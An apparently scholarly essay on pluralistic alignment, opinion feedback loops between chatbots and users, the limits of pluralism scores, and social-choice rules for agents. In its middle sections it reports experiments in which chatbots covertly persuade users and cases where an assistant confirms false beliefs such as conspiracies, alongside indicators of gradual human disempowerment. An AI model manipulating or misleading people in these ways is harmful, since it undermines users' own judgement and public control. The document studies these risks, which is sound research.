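In one mathematical model, people tell an AI system what they believe, the system combines their beliefs, and each person hears the result. People treat it as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The system then learns from their increased confidence. The group almost surely fails to reach the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as one's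 own. With 100 people, the condition is met if both weights are slightly more than 0.1.

These people do have a stable signal, because each of them keeps making accurate observations of the world. But those observations accumulate steadily while confidence in the recycled opinion grows exponentially, so the signal is too weak to correct their beliefs. In Hardt's model, the developer can prevent this growth with the penalty δ. Qiu and colleagues' model has no equivalent, so much depends on whether developers or users discount opinions they have already heard. The threshold is less alarming than it looks for a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give less weight to each opinion in a large group, which lowers the trust terms as N rises.

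They then simulated the process with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority" on a contested topic. The authority's only information was the agents' own opinions. On all four topics tested, those opinions converged near one extreme. The agents were copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and may have deferred to the authority more readily than people would.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model. The hypothesis predicts this, since developers train newer versions on more recent human data. Over the whole period, however, variety rose among users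 of GPT-3.5 and fell only among users of GPT-4. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six comparisons pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and do not know why the drops occurred.

Pluralistic alignment isn't an obvious remedy. Qiu and colleagues list it among the methods that learn from all users together, and such methods can produce lock-in across a whole group. They think personalizing the model to each user only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

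### When different groups use different models

The discussion so far assumes that everyone uses the same model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen if people choose models that suit their politics and each company trains on feedback from its own users. Each model could then match its own users' opinions well while the models moved further apart from one another.

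Some evidence suggests that people do sort themselves in this way. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. When they chose again, 71 percent returned to a model they had preferred before.

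To test whether feedback can make models diverge, the researchers took two copies of the same model and trained them on 500 survey questions. Simulated users compared the model's answers and preferred those most popular with their party in Pew Research Center surveys. For one copy, 90 percent of the simulated users were Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and for the other copy the shares were reversed. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. They repeated the procedure five times for each of three models.

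In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained each model on an equal mix of Democratic and Republican feedback, with the user's party stated in every example, to test whether a single model would learn to give different answers to users from different parties.

| Model | Questions answered differently by the two copies | Questions one model answered differently when told the user's party |
| --- | --- | --- |
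| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3–4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Inconsistent across prompt formats |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 19–24% |

In all 15 runs of the main test, the copy trained mostly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Some of the other differences between copies may be random, because the researchers didn't train two copies on the same mix of users for comparison. The effect also spread to subjects outside the training data. When the researchers removed a subject, such as foreign policy, from the training data and tested the copies on it, the Qwen copies still differed on 34 to 40 percent of questions. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

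The identity test suggests that a model can adapt to a divided public in two ways. It can move as a whole towards the people who give it feedback, as Qwen did, or it can learn to tell each side what that side prefers, as Mistral did. In the second case, Democrats and Republicans could keep using the same model while getting different answers, which would be harder for outsiders to notice. But the researchers trained each model only once for this test, so the difference may not appear again if the training is repeated.

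Pooling feedback made the two copies differ much less. In a test with an even smaller Qwen model, they differed on 31.9 percent of questions when each learned only from its own users. This fell to 16.9 percent when half the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8 percent when all of it did.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 people who repeatedly chose among four models, each of which adapted to its own users. Small initial differences between the models grew because each model attracted different users and then learned from them. This happened only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, the models stayed similar.

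The study shows that this process is possible but does not measure how common it is. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and real companies' users are probably more mixed. The simulated users' feedback was also exaggerated, because every Democrat ranked answers by their popularity among Democrats, while real people often disagree with their party. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions. The researchers did not test whether people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose accordingly. The simulated people's opinions also never changed, so the study shows only how people can influence models, not the reverse.

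If every company trained on the same pooled feedback, any error in the pool would push the whole population in the same direction, and people would have no differently trained model for comparison. Törnberg and colleagues recognize that someone would have to decide whose preferences define the pool, and call for public participation and independent oversight. Pooling would also require competitors to cooperate.

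### How much models move opinion

Researchers began studying how language models change people's opinions well before the current models. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

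Models can favour one side of an issue without being told to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The edited posts tended to shift in a consistent direction on each topic, for example in favour of gun control.

They then estimated how such edits might spread through a social network. In their mathematical model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see in other people's posts, which an AI system has edited. The starting opinions limit how far people drift, as the independent views do in the worked model. If everyone gives their starting opinion a weight of 30 percent and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards the AI system's preferred position,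 the average opinion shifts by about 1.9 times the bias of a single round of edits. If the weight is only 10 percent, it shifts by 4.7 times that bias. In simulations on real social networks, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large. The researchers didn't measure any change in real people's opinions.

Tests of distributional pluralism could miss this kind of influence. For instance, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it when editing them. A developer could correct a model's survey answers without changing how it edits.

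A company's instructions can also make a model favour one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses Grok to add context to posts. They gave it 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's explanations supported the anti-abortion posts more often than not, but only 35 percent of its claims about the posts in favour of abortion rights supported them. The researchers traced the difference to a single instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". They found no statistically significant bias without it.

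The best evidence on ordinary use suggests that such influence is weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot throughout and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

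The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect of covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants in the covert group never encountered it. But participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise it were not more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building over time. Participants with the covert chatbot were also more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

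These results count against a rapid drift like the one in the worked model. The model's drift of half a point a round equals the covert effect if a round lasts four weeks, but that effect came from a chatbot instructed to persuade. A mirror that is accidentally 5 points off would probably have less influence. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. So people seem to return towards their earlier views fairly quickly, at least while most of what they read and hear comes from other sources.

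The experiment does not rule out a slower drift in public opinion. It tested one issue for two months, and its chatbots argued supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so their effects on overall opinion partly cancelled out. A model that misrepresented public opinion in a consistent direction would push everyone the same way, on every subject they asked about, for years. People might also ask about politics more often than they do now. In one week of September 2026, about 6 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

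### When a society still steers

People have always changed their minds because of teachers, newspapers and one another, so a society doesn't lose control just because a model influences its opinions. But residents may lack control even when the city does exactly what they want, because, as in Lukes's account of power, a flaw in the chatbot's data could have shaped what they want.

A more useful test is how much the result would change if the residents' independent views or the chatbot's error changed. In the worked model with independent views, opinion ends up at the independent view plus the chatbot's error times k/r. When k and r are equal, a one-point change in either the independent view or the error moves the result by one point, so whoever sets the error, deliberately or not, has as much influence as all the residents together. If r is a fifth of k, that influence is five times as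 large as the residents'. The residents steer the outcome to the extent that it depends more on their independent views than on the error. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related idea, performative power, which measures how far a firm can change people's behaviour with its predictions.

Freezing the model would not solve the problem. Suppose the chatbot's figure of 42 percent is accurate and the developer never retrains it. The city then builds a new tram line, and 62 percent of residents would support the charge if they thought about it independently. If the chatbot influences them as much as their own judgement does, support will reach only 52 percent. If the developer kept the model accurate, support would reach 62 percent. Training a model on surveys from before chatbots existed has the same drawback. Those surveys are free of the models' influence, but a model trained on them would hold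 people to views they may have good reasons to abandon.

Developers therefore need to keep collecting opinions that their models have not shaped. They could survey people who rarely use chatbots, but these people differ from heavy users in other ways, such as age, and their number will shrink as use spreads. A better method is to compare randomly chosen groups of users who receive different versions of a model, as Velez and colleagues did. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are best placed to run such experiments because they have the users and the records. The same companies choose the reference population and correct the errors, so unless they publish the results, the public cannot know how much of its opinion came from the model.

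## Do measures of pluralism show whether a society can still steer?

Measures of pluralism do not show whether a society can still steer. They compare a model's answers with people's, but steering depends on what institutions do after people change their minds. A poor score can still indicate that a system misrepresents some group. Other measures come closer to measuring control, but each also has gaps.

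### How researchers score the three forms

A test of Overton pluralism needs to measure both coverage, the share of people's views that a reply includes, and validity, the share of views in the reply that people hold. OvertonBench measures only coverage. Wu and Bodhwani write coverage as |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H| and validity as |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|, where O_H is the set of views people hold and O_M is the set in the reply. Suppose people hold five views on a question, and a reply lists three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. A model could reach full coverage by listing 20 positions that include all five views, but its validity would then be only 5/20.

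The simplest score for steerable pluralism is accuracy, the share of replies that fit the requested perspective. When the perspective belongs to a real group, Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the instruction brings the model closer to that group's actual answers:

gain = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

Here D is any measure of distance. Suppose 30 percent of farmers support a policy. A model supports it 50 percent of the time by default and 5 percent of the time when told to answer as a farmer. The model has followed the instruction, but it has gone from 20 points too high to 25 points too low, so the gain is −5. A good test also includes questions that farmers and other people answer in nearly the same way, because a model that changes its answers to those questions is relying on a stereotype.

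For distributional pluralism, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of answers, P, and the human one, Q:

JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/M(y))

Suppose 60 percent of residents want to put buses first in the transport budget, but a model gives that answer 40 percent of the time. The midpoint M is 50–50. With logarithms to base 2, each KL term is 0.6 · log(1.2) + 0.4 · log(0.8), or about 0.029, so the divergence is also 0.029. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.17 here, or 0.14 with natural logarithms. Readers can't compare scores from two papers without knowing which measure and logarithm base each used.

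A model's predictions can be a small distance from a group's actual answers and still leave out a minority view entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group's answers split 70, 20 and 10 percent, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The model misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it omits the view held by one person in ten. A model that predicted 60, 30 and 10 would also misplace a tenth of the answers, but without omitting any view. The Jensen–Shannon distance separates the two models fairly well, at 0.24 for the first and 0.10 for the second, but an average over hundreds of questions could hide the difference.

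The human figures are uncertain too. If a survey reaches 100 members of a group and 10 of them hold a view, the true share could plausibly be from about 4 to 16 percent. This uncertainty makes small groups the hardest to test.

### What the scores have found

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built an early test, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

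Many of the questions had ordered answers, such as a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores that order, so the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale one set of answers would have to move to match the other. They rescaled it so that 1 is a perfect match. If everyone picks the top answer on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next one down scores 0.67, and a model that always picks the bottom one scores 0.

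On most topics, the models' answers matched the public's about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' answers match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback tended to match the public less well, and their answers moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. Every model represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped a little but solved none of these problems.

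Those models are long out of date, but the researchers' advice about their scores still applies. They described OpinionQA as a probe for finding failures and warned developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately, because matching the public's opinions exactly is not always desirable.

Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey adds that a score means little unless researchers state both the objective and the reference population. Combining three objectives with three types of population gives nine kinds of claim. The table shows how many times the papers that met the survey's criteria tested each kind.

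| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The strict criteria excluded 41 of the 70 papers reviewed, so the zeros don't prove that nobody has tried. Still, no paper in the table tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular region or group, which is the test the mountain farmers in the wolf example would need.

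Scores can also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) collected more than 18,000 health situations and questions on which people's values conflict, such as whether to refuse a vaccine. They tested eight models on all three forms of pluralism. Their methods included plain prompting, which instructs a model to be pluralistic, and Modular Pluralism, in which a main model draws on several smaller models, each trained to represent a different community or perspective.

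Plain prompting beat Modular Pluralism on the Overton test for the aligned versions of all eight models. With ChatGPT, for example, plain prompting covered 32 percent of the relevant values and Modular Pluralism covered 18 percent. The best result for any model was only 41 percent. The gap was narrower on the distributional test, where Modular Pluralism sometimes did best.

The Overton test looked for each value one sentence at a time, so longer replies had more chances to score. ChatGPT's replies averaged about 12 sentences with plain prompting and 5 with Modular Pluralism. Human judges still favoured plain prompting overall, but they viewed Modular Pluralism more favourably than an AI judge did. Modular Pluralism may therefore have scored lower partly because its replies were shorter.

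### Two towns with the same score

Better scoring could fix problems like these, but a pluralism score would still not measure control. Suppose two towns, Alder and Birch, each have a model that matches local opinion exactly. In both towns, the share of residents who want to put buses first rises from 40 to 60 percent, and both models change to match. Alder's council raises the bus share of its transport budget from 40 to 58 percent, while Birch's council leaves it at 40.

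Responsiveness, the change in the budget divided by the change in opinion, is 18/20, or 0.9, in Alder and 0 in Birch. But the Jensen–Shannon distance is zero in both towns, before and after opinion changes. Coverage and steering scores could also be the same in both towns. None of these formulas includes the budget, so no refinement of them could tell the towns apart.

The reverse is possible too. If Alder's model had stayed at 40 percent, its distance from public opinion would have risen to 0.17, but voters could still have pressured the council into raising the bus share to 58 percent.

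Wu and Bodhwani draw a related distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. In Birch, someone has learned what residents believe, but nobody has acted on it.

### Does policy follow public opinion?

One budget can't establish responsiveness, since Alder's council might have spent more on buses because of a national grant. Political scientists therefore compare many decisions. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the standard equation:

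policy = α + β · preferences + e

The slope β measures responsiveness, α is the starting level, and e stands for everything else. The bus share is 4 + 0.9 × support in Alder and 40 + 0 × support in Birch. When support was 40 percent, both equations gave 40, so nobody could have distinguished the towns using that year's figures alone.

The best-known and most disputed application is by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who gathered polls on 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether each took place within four years. Rich and poor Americans often wanted the same things, so Gilens looked separately at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. On these policies, support among the affluent predicted change (a slope of 0.46), while support among the poor did not (0.02). In a 2014 article based on the same data, Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded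 that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

Enns argues that selecting policies in this way can hide responsiveness. These invented figures show how:

| Who is keener | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Policies adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

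Adoption is 10 percentage points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher, whichever group is keener on the policy. But if we ignore which group is keener, adoption averages 40 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor support a policy, so the poor seem to have no influence. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears in the combined data.

When Enns accounted for which group favored a policy more, the slope for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, about the same as the 0.31 for the affluent. Without that correction, the method also implies that US policy ignored women, Democrats and independents, which is hard to believe.

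But the correction doesn't prove that the poor have influence. The invented figures fit equally well whether both groups have equal influence and policies the affluent prefer get an extra boost, or adoption depends on the affluent alone. Enns found the same problem in simulations and concluded that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds to a particular income group. Enns also questions the 2014 article's method because its results depend on an uncertain estimate of survey error. Enns found that policy followed the opinion of the public as a whole about as strongly as it followed the positions of business groups.

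The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. He suggests that most people took the claim that politicians listen to the rich as a relative one. Gilens's "affluent" group stood at the 90th income percentile, a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, so the data don't show how much influence billionaires have. One of Gelman's readers added that pollsters ask only about policies already on the agenda, and that the very rich may decide which policies get there. If so, a high β would overstate the public's control.

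Other researchers have counted how often each group gets the policy it wants. Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016) quotes a finding by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien that the rich and the middle class agree more than 90 percent of the time, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree. But these counts don't measure influence. In an earlier paper, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns showed that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, even on issues that divide the two. As the title suggests, the middle class might get roughly what it wants without having caused it.

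The same difficulty will arise with AI, and a very accurate model makes it worse. Suppose Alder's council has quietly begun to adopt whatever its model recommends. As long as the recommendations match what residents want, the budget will match both, and no amount of data on past budgets can show which one the council is following. The difference matters when the model is wrong, or when it has changed the opinions it represents, a change that may not affect its measured error.

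### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence more directly, with separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics:

- **Economy:** AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** how much widely consumed content people create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how well AI systems can persuade people or invent ideologies.
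- **Politics:** how complex legislation is, how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Most of these indicators measure participation rather than control. Birch, whose council ignores its residents, could score perfectly on them if people made every decision. A town that used AI for all its bus timetables could still be under its residents' control if they could replace the council and the software. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this problem and list as an open question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

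The indicators still make sense as early warnings. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions respond to people partly because they need them. If so, participation should fall before responsiveness does. Only the last political indicator, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, measures responsiveness directly, and the paper gives no method for calculating it.

Combining all the measures into one index would hide who has influence. A society in which ten people controlled every AI system might score well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a number from 0 to 1 as shorthand for effective human agency, but acknowledges that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

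A more modest measure is to trace public input through to a decision. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined whether governments that had invited comments on AI policy showed any evidence of using them. Australia published a report that matched public concerns to responses, such as a temporary expert group to design guardrails. A US agency, the NTIA, noted that it had sought comments for a report on the risks of open-source AI but did not show how they had influenced it. This tracing takes few resources and anyone can check it, although a government can always cite the comments that support what it had already decided.

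### Disempowerment in conversations with an assistant

Researchers have also looked for loss of control in individual conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. An AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk:

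- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that a neighbour is part of a conspiracy.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

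Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion was the most common kind, occurring in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software. Clear signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message, appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018 percent for action distortion.

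In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Risky conversations also became more common in that sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, but the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

The study covers one company's product, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what users did next. Their automated ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, which is good but leaves room for error because the scale has only four levels. They present the results as a broad picture rather than as precise rates.

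We can learn little about collective control from these figures because the researchers deliberately measured something narrower. They count people as empowered in a situation if their beliefs are accurate and their judgements and actions reflect their own values, even if they don't get the outcome they want. Every resident of Birch could be empowered in this sense.

One of their hypothetical examples does connect the two. A busy person asks an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the draft misstates the person's position. If thousands of people did the same and most of the errors favored the same side, a council that faithfully followed the comments would do something its residents didn't want. As with edited social media posts, a test of the models' own answers might miss the error.

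### What pluralism scores can still contribute

Pluralism scores are most useful when a public body uses a model to learn what people want, such as a council summarizing residents' comments. If the model can't represent the views of people over 65, even when told to, a low score for that group would reveal the problem before the council made any decisions. A high score would show only that the model didn't have this problem.

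For this purpose, the council needs a separate score for each group rather than an average over the whole town. It also needs the number of people each score is based on and a list of common views that the model never expresses. It also needs to repeat the test with new surveys, since a model that matched older residents in 2024 may not match them now.

### A study that would link the two

The pluralism benchmarks described here don't record what governments do, and Gilens's data predate language models. A study that linked the two kinds of measure could work like this:

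1. Recruit 60 councils that want to use a language model to summarize public comments. Randomly choose 20 to use an ordinary model, 20 to use one trained for pluralism, and 20 to wait.
2. List 20 decisions that each council will face, such as bus spending or library hours, and publish the list in advance. Let residents choose half of them, since a council might respond well only on subjects it picked itself.
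3. Survey residents about each decision every year for three years, without using the models, and interview extra people from groups that models tend to represent badly.
4. Score each model against the surveys, group by group. Record what the councils do, including whether they reverse decisions when residents object.
5. Estimate β, the change in policy for each change in opinion, separately for the three sets of councils.

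Events such as a jump in fuel prices can change both opinion and policy, so any single estimate of β could be misleading. Comparing the three sets is much more reliable, because random assignment means such events should affect them about equally. If the pluralistic model scored better than the ordinary one but β was the same, better representation would have made no detectable difference to responsiveness. If β rose mainly for the groups whose scores improved, poor representation had probably been making policy less responsive to them.

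The researchers would also need to know whether officials follow the model's output or the residents' views when the two disagree. They could test this in a practice exercise by giving officials the residents' original letters along with a summary that contains a deliberate error. Officials who never open the letters would make the decision the summary supports, and their town's β would depend entirely on the model.

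The study would cover 1,200 decisions, fewer than Gilens had, and local opinion often changes slowly, so the study could miss a small effect. It should still be able to distinguish a town like Alder from a town like Birch.

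## Can pluralism guide agents that act for many people at once?

An agent can use pluralism to find out what people want, but the three forms of pluralism provide either no rule or a poor one for deciding what to do when people want incompatible things. AI agents take actions, such as spending money or hiring a contractor, as well as answering questions. To act for many people at once, an agent has to turn their views into a single decision, and people who want to control the agent need a say over the rule it uses to do so.

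### Why acting differs from answering

Suppose a region is considering a dam. Some residents want a large dam, and some want a small one. Others would accept either if displaced villagers get new homes. Some want to wait for a study of the fish, and some want to leave the river alone. A chatbot can describe all five views in one reply without choosing among them. An agent in charge of the project has to decide whether to build a dam, and residents who disagree with the decision will live with the result for decades. The agent can't stay neutral by doing nothing, because then the people who want to leave the river alone get their way.

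*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes preserving disagreement in what a model says, which pluralistic alignment does, from making decisions that require people to converge on one answer, such as choosing a shared safety policy. The paper argues that the legitimacy of these decisions depends on whether the affected communities have authority over how to combine conflicting views and when the result becomes binding.

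Overton pluralism can help an agent rule out unreasonable actions, such as flooding a village without warning. But all five views on the dam are reasonable, and its definition gives the agent no grounds for choosing among them.

A steerable agent will plan the project from the farmers' or the villagers' perspective, depending on its instructions, but the definition doesn't specify who may give them. In practice, whoever deploys the agent will. If the agent then serves one group at the expense of others, as LaCroix warns, making it more steerable can't fix that, because the problem is who gives the instructions.

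### Sampling an action

A distributionally pluralistic model comes closest to a decision rule, because an agent could sample an action the way a model samples an answer. If 55 percent of residents want the dam and 45 percent don't, the agent builds it with 55 percent probability. This is equivalent to drawing one resident's name from a hat and doing what that person wants. Theorists call this a random dictatorship, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the same name for an AI policy that exactly matches the shares of preferences in a population.

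The rule gives people no reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only if their name comes up, and then they get whatever they asked for. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, no other rule treats all voters equally, never rewards a false report and never picks an option when everyone prefers another. The rule also protects minorities from permanent defeat. A group with 45 percent support could lose every majority vote for a generation, but under this rule it wins 45 percent of the time.

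The main objection to the lottery is that the agent will go against the majority on almost half of such decisions. This may be acceptable for many small, separate choices. If the agent designs 100 playgrounds, each side will get roughly its share of them. But there is only one river, so the outcomes can't even out in the same way. Gibbard himself wrote that the method "leaves too much to chance". When the agent is deciding about something divisible, such as a budget, it can split it in proportion and avoid the lottery.

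Rare views are a further problem for an agent that makes each decision by sampling one resident's view. If one resident in 100 would choose something disastrous whenever asked, the agent has a 63 percent chance of doing something disastrous at least once in 100 separate decisions. A chatbot that voices an extreme view once in 100 replies does much less damage.

Developers also can't train an agent to follow this rule using only the usual comparisons between pairs of options. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* explains that different populations can produce identical comparisons. For example, suppose half of one region's residents rank a large dam first, a small dam second and no dam last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another region, half rank the small dam first, then the large dam, then no dam, and the other half rank them in reverse. Residents of both regions split 50–50 on every pair,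 but nobody in the first region ranks the small dam first, while half of the second region does. To sample correctly, developers would have to ask people for their first choices as well.

### Linked decisions

Sampling can also produce combinations of decisions that nobody wants. Suppose 60 percent of residents want a new tax and the spending it would fund, and 40 percent want neither. If the agent samples the two decisions separately, it has a 24 percent chance (0.6 × 0.4) of introducing the tax without spending the money, and a 24 percent chance of spending the money without introducing the tax. It therefore has a 48 percent chance of making an incoherent pair of decisions, even though every resident's own view is coherent.

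The agent could fix this by picking one resident at random and following that person's view on both decisions. But it has to identify which decisions belong together. A dam affects roads, electricity prices, farming and flood insurance, and those affect other decisions in turn. The more decisions the agent groups together, the more power it gives that one resident.

Majority voting handles this tax example correctly, since 60 percent support both parts, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a town can afford either a clinic or a school, and needs a tax rise to build both. A third of residents want only the clinic, a third only the school, and a third want both and accept the tax. Each building then has two-thirds support, but two-thirds of residents oppose the tax. An agent that follows the majority on each question will commit the town to both buildings with only enough money for one. The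 philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that this kind of inconsistency is a general problem for rules that combine people's judgements one question at a time.

### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how to combine conflicting preferences into a collective decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers already face its central questions, including whose views to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. If developers don't choose a rule for combining views, their training method will still apply one. Answering the questions openly should make systems fairer, bring in knowledge that a narrow group would miss, and win wider acceptance.

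The field's most famous result limits what any rule can do. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He asked for four things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking is complete and consistent, so it can't put A above B, B above C and C above A.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking does too.
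- The group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. Most voting methods violate the last one.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with 23 voters and three options, which could be three plans for the river:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
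| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Large dam | No dam | Small dam |
| 4 | Large dam | Small dam | No dam |
| 9 | No dam | Small dam | Large dam |
| 4 | Small dam | Large dam | No dam |
| 2 | Small dam | No dam | Large dam |

Three well-known voting methods choose three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The small dam wins with 25 points, against 24 for no dam and 20 for the large dam.
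- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is the small dam. The large dam then beats no dam by 12 votes to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** compares the options two at a time. The large dam beats no dam 12–11, no dam beats the small dam 13–10, and the small dam beats the large dam 15–8. This is a cycle, so the method ignores the narrowest result, and no dam wins.

An agent could therefore know every resident's full ranking and still have no single correct decision. Representing residents' preferences better can't determine which of the three methods to use, because all three use the same information.

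Arrow's theorem does not rule out fair collective decisions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) refers to a separate argument by its authors that fair alignment with many stakeholders is impossible in a single system, and favours letting different stakeholders set their own targets. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems, and compare this to friends splitting up to go to different restaurants. Separate systems work for chatbots, but residents who disagree about the dam have to share one river. Elections also break one of Arrow's conditions, and people accept the results if they accept the method, so they need a say in choosing it.

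### The rule hidden in preference training

Standard preference training already makes this choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that, under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. An answer scores well if a randomly chosen person is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours broadly acceptable options over those that some people love and others hate. An agent trained on the 23 voters' comparisons would lean towards the small dam, although nobody decided to favour compromise.

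Small technical choices can change the rule. Many developers first replace each set of comparisons with the majority's preference, which turns the method into one that counts how many other options each option beats by majority. In the dam example, each option beats one other, so all three tie.

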